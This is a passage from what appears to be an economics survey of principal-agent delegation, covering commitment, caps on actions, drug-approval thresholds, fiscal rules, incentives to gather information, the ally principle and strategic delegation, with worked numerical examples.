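In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the best standard is higher the more promising the drug looks when the regulator sets it, so new evidence in either direction makes the regulator want to change the standard. In one case, the regulator commits to approving a drug once the probability that it benefits patients reaches 79%. It sets the standard that low to keep the company going through disappointing results. When the probability reaches 79%, the company no longer needs that encouragement, and the regulator would rather ask for more evidence, but it has to approve the drug. If the probability instead falls to 14%, the company is about to give up. The regulator would then like to lower the standard, since approving at any probability above 50% is better for patients than losing the drug.

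A regulator can plan for bad results by writing concessions into its original rule. In *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, McClellan (2022) finds that the best rule lowers the approval threshold as the research proceeds. As Henry and Ottaviani describe an earlier version of this work, the regulator holds the threshold fixed until the company is about to quit, then lowers it just enough to keep the company testing, and stops at even odds. When the company has private information about its drug, McClellan finds that the regulator may also offer a fast track, a low threshold that applies only for a limited time.

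The regulator may also commit to a standard that it will later consider too strict. Suppose it counts the cost of trials as well as the benefit to patients, and the drug's price is high. The company then has a strong incentive to test the drug even if it has little promise. Henry and Ottaviani show that the regulator should set a stricter standard than it would choose without commitment, to discourage some of this testing. Once a drug has good results, though, the regulator would rather approve it than make the company pay for further trials. If a drug looks poor enough from the start, the best standard is so high that the company never begins testing. The FDA can also block human trials directly. Of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013, it put about 9% on hold and later authorised about half of those held.

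A strict standard can also keep out companies that already know their drug is useless. Tetenov (2014) considers how likely a useless drug should be to pass its trial by luck. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a 5% chance of passing is worth $50 million on average, so the company gains nothing by trying. Tetenov shows that a regulator that doesn't want to guess how many drugs work does best in the worst case by setting this chance equal to the trial's cost divided by the value of approval. Here too the regulator will want to relax the rule later, because if the rule keeps every useless drug out, even the drugs that fail their trials work.

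These arguments assume that the company can't fake its results. Felgenhauer and Xu (2020), in *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation*, study a sender who can either search for a surprising result through private experiments or fake one. A higher threshold makes an honest success harder to find, so it may encourage the sender to cheat.

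## Whether the principal will keep its promise

A principal that has promised to act on reports in a certain way may be tempted to break its promise once it hears a report, just as a regulator may want to change its standard in the middle of a drug's trials. With a bias of 0.1, the cap of 0.9 can be written as a rule for acting on reports. The principal promises to add 0.1 to any report up to 0.8, and to choose 0.9 if the agent says that the state is higher. If the agent truthfully reports a state of 0.5, the principal has promised to choose 0.6 but now knows that 0.5 is best. Breaking the promise would reduce its loss by 0.1², or 0.01. It is equally tempted after every other report up to 0.8. If the agent says that the state is above 0.8, the principal isn't tempted, because 0.9 is then its own best guess. An agent who expects the principal to break its promise has no reason to tell the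 truth, and the principal's loss rises from 0.0087 back to the 0.031 of cheap talk.

A menu produces the same actions as the rule if the principal keeps its word, but the promise can be easier to keep with a menu. Suppose the car owner sets a limit and the mechanic does the work. His choice of 0.6 reveals a state of 0.5 as clearly as a report would, but by the time the owner finds out, the car is finished. The owner only has to refrain from intervening, whereas under the rule the owner has to order work that both know is excessive.

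This advantage is lost if the mechanic has to phone for approval before he starts, because the owner then learns the state in time to use it, and the temptation is again 0.01. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that delegation within an organisation always has this weakness, because the boss can overturn any subordinate's decision. A firm could avoid this weakness by selling that part of the business to the agent, but it may need the same assets for other purposes.

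### A principal who can only rule actions out

Some principals can commit only to ruling out certain actions. Kolotilin, Li and Li give the example of a university that must either grant a professor tenure or dismiss them at the end of a probationary period. The university has ruled out postponing the decision or offering more pay without tenure, but it hasn't promised to follow the department's recommendation. This kind of commitment is easier for a court to enforce, because the court only has to verify the final decision and not what the agent said beforehand.

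At a bias of 0.1, the best actions to keep are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The agent recommends 0.5 when the state is between 0.3 and 0.5. The principal would then like to take 0.4, but it has ruled that out, and 0.3 is as far from 0.4 as 0.5 is, so it has no reason to overrule the agent. If the actions were only 0.15 apart, the principal would still want to go 0.1 below each recommendation on average, and the next action down would be closer to that than the recommended one. Evenly spaced actions therefore must be at least twice the bias apart, which limits how many the principal can keep.

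| Arrangement | Loss at a bias of 0.1 | Loss at a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Ruling actions out, then listening | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Best cap, with a promise not to intervene | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

Ruling actions out gets the principal most of the benefit of full commitment. At a bias of 0.3, cheap talk conveys nothing, but a principal that keeps only the actions 0.34 and 0.66 can get the agent to say truthfully whether the state is above 0.2. Both actions are higher than the principal would like, given what it learns. Kolotilin and colleagues find that this arrangement beats full delegation at any bias from about 0.197 up to 0.5. At 0.5, it becomes no better than ignoring the agent.

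Allowing more actions doesn't always reduce the loss. At a bias of 0.12, the principal could keep its promise with five actions, but they would have to be so far apart that the agent would recommend the lowest in only 2% of states. The loss would be 0.018. With four actions, at about 0.15, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.85, it would be 0.016.

### Committing to part of the decision

A principal may also be able to commit to a starting point while keeping some freedom to adjust it. American workplace safety inspectors calculate a basic penalty from the gravity of a violation, then adjust it within limits for things like the employer's size and good faith. In Washington State, insurers that price certain commercial policies this way can raise or lower the standard premium by up to 25%. Han and Xiong (2026) prove in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment* that, under fairly general conditions, a principal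 with this kind of discretion can achieve everything a fully committed one can.

The contract can set a starting point that allows for the principal's later adjustment. Suppose the principal can change the action by up to 0.05 after hearing a report. When the agent reports 0.5, the final action should be 0.6, but the principal will go as low as it can. The contract therefore sets the starting point at 0.65, and the principal cuts it to 0.6. The agent gets the same action as under full commitment, so it has the same reason to be truthful. This works only if the limit on adjustments holds.

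The argument fails when the principal commits to one thing and keeps discretion over another. For example, a firm can promise a wage and then decide how hard the employee has to work. A heavier workload isn't equivalent to a lower wage, so adjusting the wage in advance doesn't generally offset it.

Even if no contract can specify the action, the principal may still be able to commit to something else that depends on the agent's message. It could let the message determine who makes the decision, and Krahmer (2006), *Message-contingent delegation*, takes its title from this kind of arrangement. In the numerical example, this does no better than full delegation unless the agent has to pay for the decision right, because the agent would always send the message that gives it the decision. The principal could also pay for reports, an idea Han and Xiong credit to Krishna and Morgan (2008). With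 a bias of 0.1, to get truthful reports and remain free to act on them, the principal would have to reduce the payment by 0.2 for each one-unit increase in the reported state. If it can't charge the agent, the cheapest such scheme pays 0.2 in the lowest state and nothing in the highest, or 0.1 on average. That is more than the 0.083 the principal would lose by ignoring the agent.

### Promises that protect later promises

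A principal that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly has a reason to keep its promise even if no court would enforce that promise. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, model a principal that meets a new agent in each period. In their 2004 draft, everyone later learns what each agent said, what the principal did and what the state was. If the principal breaks its promise, agents stop trusting it, and from then on it gets only the best outcome that cheap talk allows.

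Let δ be the weight that the principal gives to a payoff one period away, relative to the same payoff now. A gain of G in every future period is then worth δG + δ²G + …, or δG/(1 − δ), today. The principal keeps its promise if

gain from breaking it now ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × gain per period from being trusted.

With the best cap at a bias of 0.1, the principal gains at most 0.01 by breaking its promise. It gains 0.022 per period from being trusted, the difference between 0.031 and 0.0087. It therefore keeps the promise if δ is at least 0.31. This doesn't require much patience, but δ is also lower when there may be no next period, for example because a manager expects to leave.

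| Bias | Most the principal gains by breaking its promise | Gain per period from being trusted | Lowest δ at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.029 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.009 | 0.95 |

Trust is easy to maintain when the agent's bias is small, because as the bias shrinks, the principal's temptation to break its promise falls faster than the loss from cheap talk. When the bias is large, the temptation is strong, and even a trusted principal gains little from the agent.

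A principal too impatient to keep to the best cap can make a more modest promise. Suppose δ is 0.2 and the bias is 0.1. The principal can offer three actions, each 0.05 above what it would choose given what the agent's request reveals. It would then gain only 0.0025 by breaking its word, and the agent reveals as much as it would in cheap talk with half the bias. The principal's loss is 0.018, well below the 0.031 it would lose in cheap talk with the full bias. Alonso and Matouschek prove that when trust is too low to support a range of continuous choices, the best promise is always a list of separate actions. They suggest that this is why a dean might let a department hire either two junior professors or one senior professor, but not three junior professors, even when the junior candidates are unusually good.

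Such a principal would do even better to transfer its authority outright, if it legally can. Full delegation gives it a loss of 0.010 and requires no trust. But the option to delegate makes a promise harder for other principals to keep. If a principal could hand over authority after breaking its word, its loss in each later period would rise only from 0.0087 to 0.010, and the best cap would then require a δ of at least 0.88.

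Reputation can also keep the agent honest. Alonso and Matouschek mention British civil servants, who stay in post when governments change. An official with a bias of 0.1 gains at most 0.01 by exaggerating once, but gains 0.031 per period if ministers can trust the official's reports. The official will therefore report honestly in every state if δ is at least 0.24, which is lower than the δ the principal needs to keep its promise. The principal then has no loss.

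### When the agent can break the limit

So far the agent has had to stay within the permitted set, but governments comply with rules limiting deficits, debt or spending only about half the time, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Halac and Yared (2022) in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*. The same figures show that 92 countries had such rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990. In Halac and Yared's model, society is the principal and the government is the agent. The government knows how badly the country needs extra spending but cares too little about the future. Society can punish a breach only up to a maximum, and the punishment hurts society as well.

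A similar problem arises in the numerical example if the agent can exceed the cap but doing so imposes a penalty of 0.01 on each party. With a cap of 0.9, the agent exceeds it in every state above 0.9. In those states the principal bears both the agent's bias and the penalty, and its loss is 0.0103, slightly more than with no cap. With a cap of 1, the agent never gains by exceeding it, and the loss is 0.0093. The weak penalty therefore calls for a looser cap. Halac and Yared find the same for deficit limits, and their model implies that a country should tighten its limit when it strengthens enforcement.

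They also find that a breach should trigger either the maximum penalty or none. Under a condition that many common distributions satisfy, the best rule is a single limit with the maximum penalty for exceeding it. If penalties are weak and the emergencies that would lead to a breach are rare enough, the best limit is one that the government will exceed in those emergencies and be penalized for exceeding. A looser limit would avoid those penalties, but it would allow more overspending in ordinary times. A 50% compliance rate therefore doesn't show whether the rules are well or badly designed.

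This analysis assumes that society will carry out the punishment even though it suffers too. In Halac and Yared (2017), *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Self-Enforcement*, the government has no outside enforcer, so it must also be willing to go through with the punishment. The punishment is a period in which the rules push the government to overspend, and discipline returns once the government has complied with those rules.

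### Being believed and choosing well

The principal has to choose a good commitment before it knows the facts, and then resist the temptation to break it. The agent also has to know that the principal will resist.

Suppose the principal promises to grant any request and intends to do so. The bias is 0.1, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that the principal will instead infer the state from the request and act on that. The agent then exaggerates by 0.2, and the honest principal loses 0.04, just as the naive clients did when the financial adviser couldn't tell them from sophisticated ones. The principal would have lost 0.010 if the agent had believed the promise, and 0.031 if it had promised nothing and just listened. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies a related case, in which the principal knows how tempted it will be to renege but can't prove this to the agent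 before offering a contract.

A commitment that the agent believes and the principal keeps can still be a mistake. If the principal thinks the bias is 0.3, it sets a cap of 0.7, but if the bias is actually 0.1, the loss is 0.015, which is 50% more than with no cap. It can be just as hard for the principal to judge which states are likely. He and colleagues give the example of a headquarters entering a new market with too little experience to know how often different conditions will arise there.

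Making the cap easier to exceed would limit the damage from such a mistake. If the agent could exceed the cap of 0.7, and doing so lowered each side's payoff by 0.01, the principal's loss at a bias of 0.1 would fall from 0.015 to 0.012. But if the bias really were 0.3, the agent would exceed the cap in half of all states, and the principal's loss would rise from 0.054 to 0.092.

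## Removing options so that the agent gathers information

The agent in every example so far has known the state from the start. But a mechanic usually has to spend an hour inspecting the car first, and he may skip the inspection if a middling repair is acceptable whatever the state of the car. The owner can't tell whether he looked. Paying him according to how well the repair turns out would help, but many principals can't tie pay to results. A judge's salary, for example, doesn't depend on the quality of the verdicts. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay 2005) shows that a principal who can't tie pay to results can benefit from forbidding the safe, middling options, even when principal and agent agree completely about which action is best in each state.

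Szalay's simplest example has three states and fits a judge who has to read a long case file. The evidence incriminates the defendant with probability 3/8, exonerates the defendant with probability 3/8, and is insufficient either way with probability 1/4. Suppose the judge could convict, acquit or choose some compromise, which is the right verdict when the evidence is insufficient. The judge and society each lose 4 if the verdict is one step away from the right one, and 16 if it is two steps away.

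A judge who doesn't read the file will compromise, for an average loss of 3. Reading the file removes this loss, so the judge reads it only if the effort costs less than 3. Now forbid the compromise. A judge who hasn't read the file has to guess, and loses 7 on average. One who has read it loses 4 when the evidence is insufficient and nothing otherwise, which averages 1. Reading is now worth 6. If it costs the judge between 3 and 6, the ban is what gets the file read, and society's loss falls from 3 to 1. (Counting the judge's losses and effort too, the ban is worthwhile only up to a cost of 4.)

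### How wide to make the gap

In the numerical example, let the bias be zero, so both parties want the action to equal the state. The agent now chooses an effort e, the probability that it learns the state. Otherwise it learns nothing. Effort lowers the agent's payoff by e²/16, and the principal sees neither the effort nor whether the agent learned the state.

With every action permitted, an agent who learns the state loses nothing, while one who doesn't chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12. Extra effort reduces the agent's payoff by e/8 per unit, so the agent stops where e/8 equals the 1/12 it gains from learning the state, at an effort of 0.67. The principal's loss is a third of 1/12, or 0.028. If the agent counted the principal's loss as well as its own, it would exert enough effort to be certain of learning the state.

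Suppose the principal forbids every action within a distance w of 0.5. An agent who has learned nothing must now move w away from its preferred action, which raises its loss to 1/12 + w². An agent who knows the state is affected only if the state lies inside the gap, and then it can take the nearer end, so its average loss is just (2/3)w³. Learning the state is now worth

1/12 + w² − (2/3)w³,

and the agent's effort is eight times this, up to a maximum of 1.

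| Forbidden actions | Effort | Principal's loss | Agent's loss, including effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.025 | 0.059 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.012 | 0.068 |
| 0.28 to 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 0.081 |

The fourth row shows the best result the principal can get from a gap like this. The gap is just wide enough that the agent makes certain of learning the state, and a wider one would only make the informed agent's actions worse.

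A gap doesn't always help. A small one adds w² to the principal's loss whenever the agent fails to learn the state, or (1 − e)w² on average. It also raises the value of learning to the agent from 1/12 to about 1/12 + w². Effort here is proportional to that value, so it rises by about 12w² × e. Each unit of extra effort reduces the principal's loss by 1/12, for a total reduction of about e·w². This exceeds the added loss only if e > 1/2, so the agent must already be learning the state more than half the time.

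Wide gaps are a partial exception because they sometimes reduce the principal's loss. Suppose effort e lowers the agent's payoff by e²/10. The agent's initial effort is then 0.42 and the principal's loss is 0.049. Forbidding 0.3 to 0.7 raises the loss to 0.054. But forbidding everything from 0.1 to 0.9 makes being uninformed so bad for the agent that it exerts enough effort to learn the state for certain, and the loss falls to 0.043. When initial effort is below about 0.39, no gap centred on 0.5 helps, however wide.

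The last column of the table shows that the agent dislikes all of this. In Szalay's main model, the principal has to pay a fixed wage high enough to make the job worth taking, so it compensates the agent for the extra effort and losses while also bearing its own losses. With these payoffs, a small gap is then worthwhile only if initial effort is above two thirds.

Szalay proves that the best permitted set always includes the extreme actions and has at most one gap, centred on the action that both parties would choose without information. An agent would take an extreme action only if it had learned something, so removing those actions would make learning less valuable. Szalay also finds that, in the cases that can be solved, the gap is widest for agents who care a moderate amount about the decision. Agents who care very little would need too much pressure to investigate, and those who care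 a great deal investigate anyway.

The large improvement in the table owes a lot to the cost of effort, since the agent can buy certainty at a moderate price. Szalay mostly assumes that the last few percentage points of certainty become ever more expensive. One cost function with this property is

κ[(1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e],

where a higher κ makes information dearer. If κ is 0.05, the agent's initial effort is 0.81. The best gap runs from 0.38 to 0.62 and raises effort to only 0.86, and the principal's loss falls by about 4%. In an example of Szalay's with the same kind of cost function, where the principal also has to compensate the agent, the best gap removes about 4.5% of the possible actions. It removes about 17% when nearly all the probability is on the two most extreme states.

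The principal also has to keep to the rule when the agent has learned nothing, even though both would then prefer to take 0.5. A cap on a biased agent prevents something that only the agent wants, but here nobody gains from enforcement once the investigation is over. If the agent expects the principal to relent, its effort goes back to 0.67. Szalay therefore limits the argument to rules that the principal can't easily revise case by case, such as the verdicts a court may reach, or that it keeps for the sake of its reputation. Szalay also suggests that fund managers sometimes bind themselves by agreeing to pay a large fine if they merely track the index.

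### When the agent is biased too

An agent with a bias of 0.1 who learns nothing wants to take 0.6, and the principal would rather it took 0.5. Ball and Gao study agents who both are biased and have to pay for information. They find that if the bias is small, the principal's best permitted set has a cap and also a gap around the agent's initial favourite, here 0.6. (Bias alone can justify a gap if high states are rare enough, but they assume that this isn't the case.)

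The ends of the gap are equally far from 0.6, and Ball and Gao assume that an indifferent agent takes the lower end. Even a tiny gap then brings the uninformed agent's action closer to 0.5, which helps the principal whether or not the agent works harder. With an unbiased agent, a tiny gap can help the principal only through its effect on effort. When all states are equally likely, the principal therefore does best with some gap at any bias up to 0.25, for every cost function Ball and Gao allow.

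The cap should be looser than the one for an agent who already knows the state. At a bias of 0.1, that cap was 0.9. If the cost of effort e is e²/16, imposing the same cap here would lower the agent's effort from 0.67 to 0.65, because learning that the state was high would be less useful to the agent. Raising the cap restores some of the incentive to gather information.

When the bias is larger, the principal can do better by dropping the gap and setting a cap somewhere between its own initial favourite and the agent's. Ball and Gao also describe an arrangement that can be best when information is very expensive. The principal permits a range of low actions and one isolated action higher than either party would want in any state. The agent takes this action only when it learns that the state is very high. Both would then prefer a slightly lower action, but the chance to use the high one gives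 the agent a reason to investigate.

More surprisingly, the principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. Suppose that an unbiased agent faces a gap from 0.38 to 0.62 and fails to learn the state a quarter of the time. After a failure, its action is 0.12 away from what the principal would choose, which adds 0.0144 to the principal's loss. If the principal instead uses an agent whose bias is 0.03 and shifts the whole permitted set up by 0.03, the new agent faces the same problem as the old one, moved up by 0.03, so it works equally hard. After a failure, it takes 0.41, which is 0.09 from the principal's choice and adds 0.0081 to the loss.

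The principal's loss is 0.0063 lower in a quarter of cases, or about 0.0016 lower on average. When the agent succeeds, its actions are 0.03 too high, which adds 0.0009 to the loss in three quarters of cases, or about 0.0007 on average. The net effect is that the principal's loss falls from 0.0253 to 0.0244. The gap leaves an uninformed agent worse off, and this harms the principal less when the agent is slightly biased.

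Ball and Gao prove that some small bias is better than none if losses are quadratic, the distribution of states is symmetric, and

c′(e₀) / c″(e₀) > 1 − e₀.

Here e₀ is the effort an unbiased agent would choose with full discretion, c′ is the marginal cost of effort, and c″ is how fast that marginal cost rises. The condition requires the agent to be working fairly hard already and to respond to a stronger incentive. With the cost function above and equally likely states, e₀ must be above about 63%. There must also be some risk that the agent fails to learn the state. In the fourth row of the table the agent always learns it, so the principal never suffers from the punishment and a bias could only hurt.

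The effect is small. In the case that Ball and Gao calculate, the principal's favourite bias is never more than about 0.045. When κ is 0.08, which is close to where the benefit peaks, the best bias lowers the principal's loss by about 0.0007, from a starting point of roughly 0.029. An agent whose information was even slightly cheaper would be worth as much. (A difference of opinion, as opposed to a difference of aims, can also make an adviser investigate more.)

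### Giving up the right to overrule

The principal can forbid a middling option only if it can describe that option in advance. When a company asks an employee to look for new projects, neither may know what the projects will be. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies a principal who can decide in advance only who will choose the project. It finds that an agent with the right to choose has more reason to investigate, because the principal can't overrule the agent's choice.

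Suppose a manager and an employee each gain 1 from their own favourite project, 0.6 on average from the other's favourite, and nothing if they do no project. The manager finds out about the projects half the time. The employee can find out for certain, but doing so lowers the employee's payoff by 0.6. An uninformed party prefers doing nothing to picking a project blindly.

If the manager has the final say, the employee's investigation matters only in the half of cases where the manager knows nothing and approves whatever the employee suggests. Investigating is then worth 0.5 to the employee, too little to justify the effort. If the employee has the final say, he always gets his favourite project by investigating. If he doesn't investigate, he depends on the manager's suggestions, which are worth 0.3 to him on average. Investigating is now worth 0.7 to him, so he does it, and the manager's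 average gain rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

The manager gives up control in exchange. If investigating reduced the employee's payoff by only 0.4, he would do it under either arrangement, and the manager would get 0.8 by keeping the final say and 0.6 by giving it up. Delegation benefits the manager only when it changes how hard the employee works or saves her enough effort.

A manager can also encourage initiative without formally giving up any authority. Aghion and Tirole point out that a manager who supervises many people has little time to check each proposal, and so has to accept most of them. Urgent deadlines have a similar effect. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager still has formal authority but the employee has real authority.

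An agent investigates when it expects to do something different as a result. The threat of being overruled makes that less likely, and so does a safe option that is good enough without investigation. This is why Aghion and Tirole can motivate the agent by giving it more freedom, while Szalay can do so by removing some of its options. An employer can sensibly promise not to overrule an employee and also refuse to accept "more research needed" as an answer.

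### Whether restrictions put people off

These models assume that an agent cares about the permitted set only for the actions it allows. People may also resent being restricted, and work less as a result. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a laboratory. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none, and the principal received two points for each one the agent gave up. Before the agent chose how many to give, the principal could either require a minimum or leave the choice free. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group.

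Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. The requirement would help a principal facing selfish agents, who would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled. The average contribution fell from about 25 points to 12 when the minimum was 5, and from 23 to 17.5 when it was 10. With a minimum of 20, the averages were almost the same, because the requirement forced the least generous agents to give about as much extra as the others withheld. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust.

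Later evidence suggests that the reaction is real but often weaker. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that some agents give less when controlled, but the effect was usually too small to make control significantly less effective. When they asked participants how motivated they would feel in hypothetical work situations, the answers resembled those in the original study. They then ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs again outweighed the benefits. People seem more willing to punish control when doing so doesn't affect anyone's earnings. Outside the laboratory, *Is There a 'Hidden Cost of Control' in Naturally-Occurring Markets?* found little sign that control backfires in data from nearly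 3,000 households, even though the workers responded to how others treated them.

None of these agents had to find anything out, and the minimum in the laboratory removed ungenerous choices rather than safe ones. An agent might take a ban on compromise less personally, particularly if it applied to everyone in the same job. Still, resentment could cancel the benefit of a gap even if effort didn't fall below its original level. In the numerical example, forbidding 0.3 to 0.7 makes each failure worse for the principal, who breaks even only if effort rises from 0.67 to 0.81. If resentment made every level of effort 17% more burdensome to the agent, effort would rise only to 0.81, and the principal would gain nothing from the gap.

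## Choosing whom to entrust

A principal can often choose its agent as well as the agent's options. According to the *ally principle*, the principal should entrust the decision to the available agent whose preferences are closest to its own. The principle holds in the numerical example, where the closest agent is the one with the smallest bias, because the principal's loss under the best cap rises with the bias up to 0.5. Beyond that point, the principal ignores the agent.

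To see why, suppose the principal has set a cap of 0.8 for an agent with a bias of 0.2 and then finds one with a bias of 0.1. It can keep the same cap. In states up to 0.6, the new agent's action is 0.1 too high instead of 0.2. In states from 0.6 to 0.7, the old agent takes 0.8, while the new one takes a lower action that is still above what the principal wants. In higher states, both take 0.8. The new agent is therefore at least as good in every state, and the loss falls from 0.029 to 0.010. Raising the cap to 0.9 then lowers it to 0.0087.

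An agent with no bias is even harder to improve on, because it does exactly what the principal would do with the same information. Another agent can be better only if it knows more, or if its preferences affect something besides the choice itself, such as how hard it investigates or how other people behave.

### Legislatures and agencies

Political scientists mostly study the ally principle using models in which a legislature (the principal) delegates to a government agency (the agent). *Theories of Delegation in Political Science* (Bendor, Glazer and Hammond, 2000) surveys these models. According to *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010), they generally imply that a legislature should pick the ideologically closest agency if the candidates are otherwise alike.

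The principle is hard to test because researchers rarely have a good measure of what an agency wants. Many instead compare unified government, where one party controls both the legislature and the executive, with divided government. Jo describes mixed results. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less under divided government. John Huber and Charles Shipan looked at how detailed state Medicaid laws were, since a more detailed law leaves an agency less discretion, but Jo considers their results unclear. Craig Volden found no link with divided government in six decades of state welfare laws.

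Feinstein and Nou (2023), in *Strategic subdelegation*, measured preferences more directly. They collected 1,596 published transfers of authority from US political appointees to civil servants between 1979 and 2019, and used campaign donations to estimate the ideological distance between each agency's head and its career staff. An agency at the 75th percentile of this distance made an estimated 1.46 fewer transfers a year than one at the 25th (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.3). This difference is larger than the average of 0.98, which is possible because a few agencies made many transfers in some years and most made none. The relationship was negative and statistically significant in all 18 versions of the analysis.

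Few civil servants donate to campaigns, and agencies don't publish every transfer. The appointees were also deciding whether to delegate to the staff they had, which is a different problem from choosing an agent. Jo illustrates the difference with a model by Huber and Nolan McCarty, in which agencies have little capacity to carry out policy. There, the legislature gives more discretion to a more distant agency but would still prefer a closer one.

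Jo's own model treats an agency as a boss and a subordinate instead of a single agent. The legislature does best by appointing a boss whose bias offsets the subordinate's. Suppose the subordinate acts first and wants an action 0.3 higher than the legislature does. The boss can then change the action, but this adds 0.04 to her loss, which is otherwise the squared distance between the final action and her favourite. She therefore accepts any action within 0.2 of her favourite. If she wants the same action as the legislature, the subordinate chooses one 0.2 higher than the legislature wants. If she wants an action 0.2 lower than the legislature does, the highest action she will accept is the legislature's favourite, so the subordinate chooses that.

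### A loyal novice or a biased expert

The ally principle also assumes that the candidates are equally competent. Suppose one candidate shares the principal's aims but can tell only whether the state is above or below 0.5. This novice chooses 0.25 or 0.75, and the principal's loss is 0.021. With an expert who has a bias of 0.1 and full discretion, the loss is 0.010, so the principal should prefer the expert. If the expert's bias is 0.2, the principal's loss rises to 0.040 and the novice is the better choice.

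In general, an agent with full discretion gives the principal a loss of

b² + v,

where v is the variance of the agent's errors in estimating the state. A biased expert who makes no errors therefore beats a loyal novice whenever b² is below the novice's v. Here that means a bias below 0.144, or below about 0.163 if the principal can also impose the best cap.

But Anesi and Seidmann find that, among agents with the same bias, the principal can do better with one who can't tell some of the states apart, if the bias is neither very small nor very large. Suppose an amateur with a bias of 0.1 knows only which quarter of the range the state is in, and the principal permits only the midpoints of the quarters, 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. In the lowest quarter, the amateur would like 0.225, which is closer to 0.125 than to 0.375, so it picks the correct midpoint. It does the same in every other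 quarter, and the principal's loss is 0.0052. With an expert of the same bias, the smallest loss the principal can achieve is 0.0087. An expert offered the four midpoints would take the next one up whenever the state was within 0.1 of the top of one of the lower three quarters.

Anesi and Seidmann apply this to evidence that political appointees know less than career officials. A less expert agent may be more useful, so such evidence doesn't prove that presidents sacrifice competence for loyalty. But the advantage depends on restricting the agent's choices. With full discretion, the less expert agent would give the principal a loss of 0.015, compared with 0.010 for the expert.

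### Advisers who disagree

If candidates have to gather their own information, their preferences may affect how hard they look. Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009) studies an adviser who wants the same outcome as the principal but has a different opinion about what the state probably is. The adviser chooses how much effort to put into finding evidence, and he can hide what he finds but can't falsify it. The principal then decides.

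Suppose the principal initially expects the state to be 0 and the adviser expects it to be 0.5. Each considers the state to have a variance of 1, and the evidence has an error variance of 1, so both would move their estimates halfway towards it. Without evidence, the principal takes 0, which the adviser thinks is 0.5 too low on average. With evidence, their disagreement shrinks to 0.25. If the principal is certain to see whatever the adviser finds, the value of the evidence to the adviser is

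0.5 + (0.5² − 0.25²) ≈ 0.69.

The first 0.5 comes from reducing uncertainty and would be the same for an adviser who agreed with the principal. The rest comes from the prospect of persuading the principal, and it makes the dissenter work harder.

If the adviser can hide evidence, he will sometimes suppress results that would move the principal away from the adviser's opinion. The principal is therefore suspicious when the adviser reports nothing, which gives the adviser a further reason to look for evidence he can show. Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is better than none, because when the disagreement is small, the harm from hidden evidence is negligible compared with the benefit of the extra effort. If effort is fixed, an adviser who shares the principal's opinion is best.

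A small difference in aims need not help in the same way. An adviser who always wants the action to be 0.1 higher than the principal does will want this whatever the evidence shows, so finding evidence doesn't bring their preferred actions closer together. Handing the decision to a dissenting adviser would also remove his reason to persuade anyone. The slightly biased agent in the previous section was useful for a different reason, which was that the principal could lose less by restricting its options.

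### Agents chosen for their effect on others

A principal who can't resist a temptation may want to delegate to an agent who doesn't feel it. Kenneth Rogoff made this argument about central banks in a 1985 paper that Bendor and colleagues cite. Once people have set their wages, a government can raise output by creating more inflation than they expected. But people anticipate this and demand higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output.

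In a simple version, society's loss is inflation squared plus the square of the gap between output and a target 1% above its normal level. Each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 1%, and random shocks with a standard deviation of 2% also affect output. The central banker sees the shock before choosing inflation.

| Weight the banker gives to output, relative to inflation | Average inflation | Society's loss |
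|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as society) | 1% | 4.0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5% | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 5.0 |

The best banker cares about output roughly half as much as society does. A banker who shares society's preferences gives in to the same temptation, while one who cares only about inflation does nothing to soften the shocks. The arrangement works only if society can't overrule the banker later, and society will want to after a bad enough shock. A principal has the same problem keeping a promise about how it will act on reports.

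An agent with different aims can also improve a principal's bargaining position. Thomas Schelling, in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, gave the example of extortionists who send thugs and sadists to collect their money. Victims believe that such people will carry out a threat even after it has failed, when others would see no point in doing so.

The same logic applies to selling a house. Suppose the seller would accept £200,000, the buyer would pay £300,000, and they would normally split the difference at £250,000. If the seller hands the sale to someone known to prefer no sale to any price below £260,000, splitting the difference gives £280,000. But if the buyer responds by sending someone who won't pay more than £240,000, there is no sale.

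Economists including John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied this idea, called *strategic delegation*, to competing firms in the 1980s. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 1 minus their combined output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 0.111. If one firm openly hires a manager who also cares about sales volume, that firm can produce 1/2. Its rival then cuts output to 1/4, and the first firm earns 0.125. If both firms choose such managers, each produces 0.4 and earns only 0.08. In both examples, the other side has to know the agent's aims and believe the principal won't step in.

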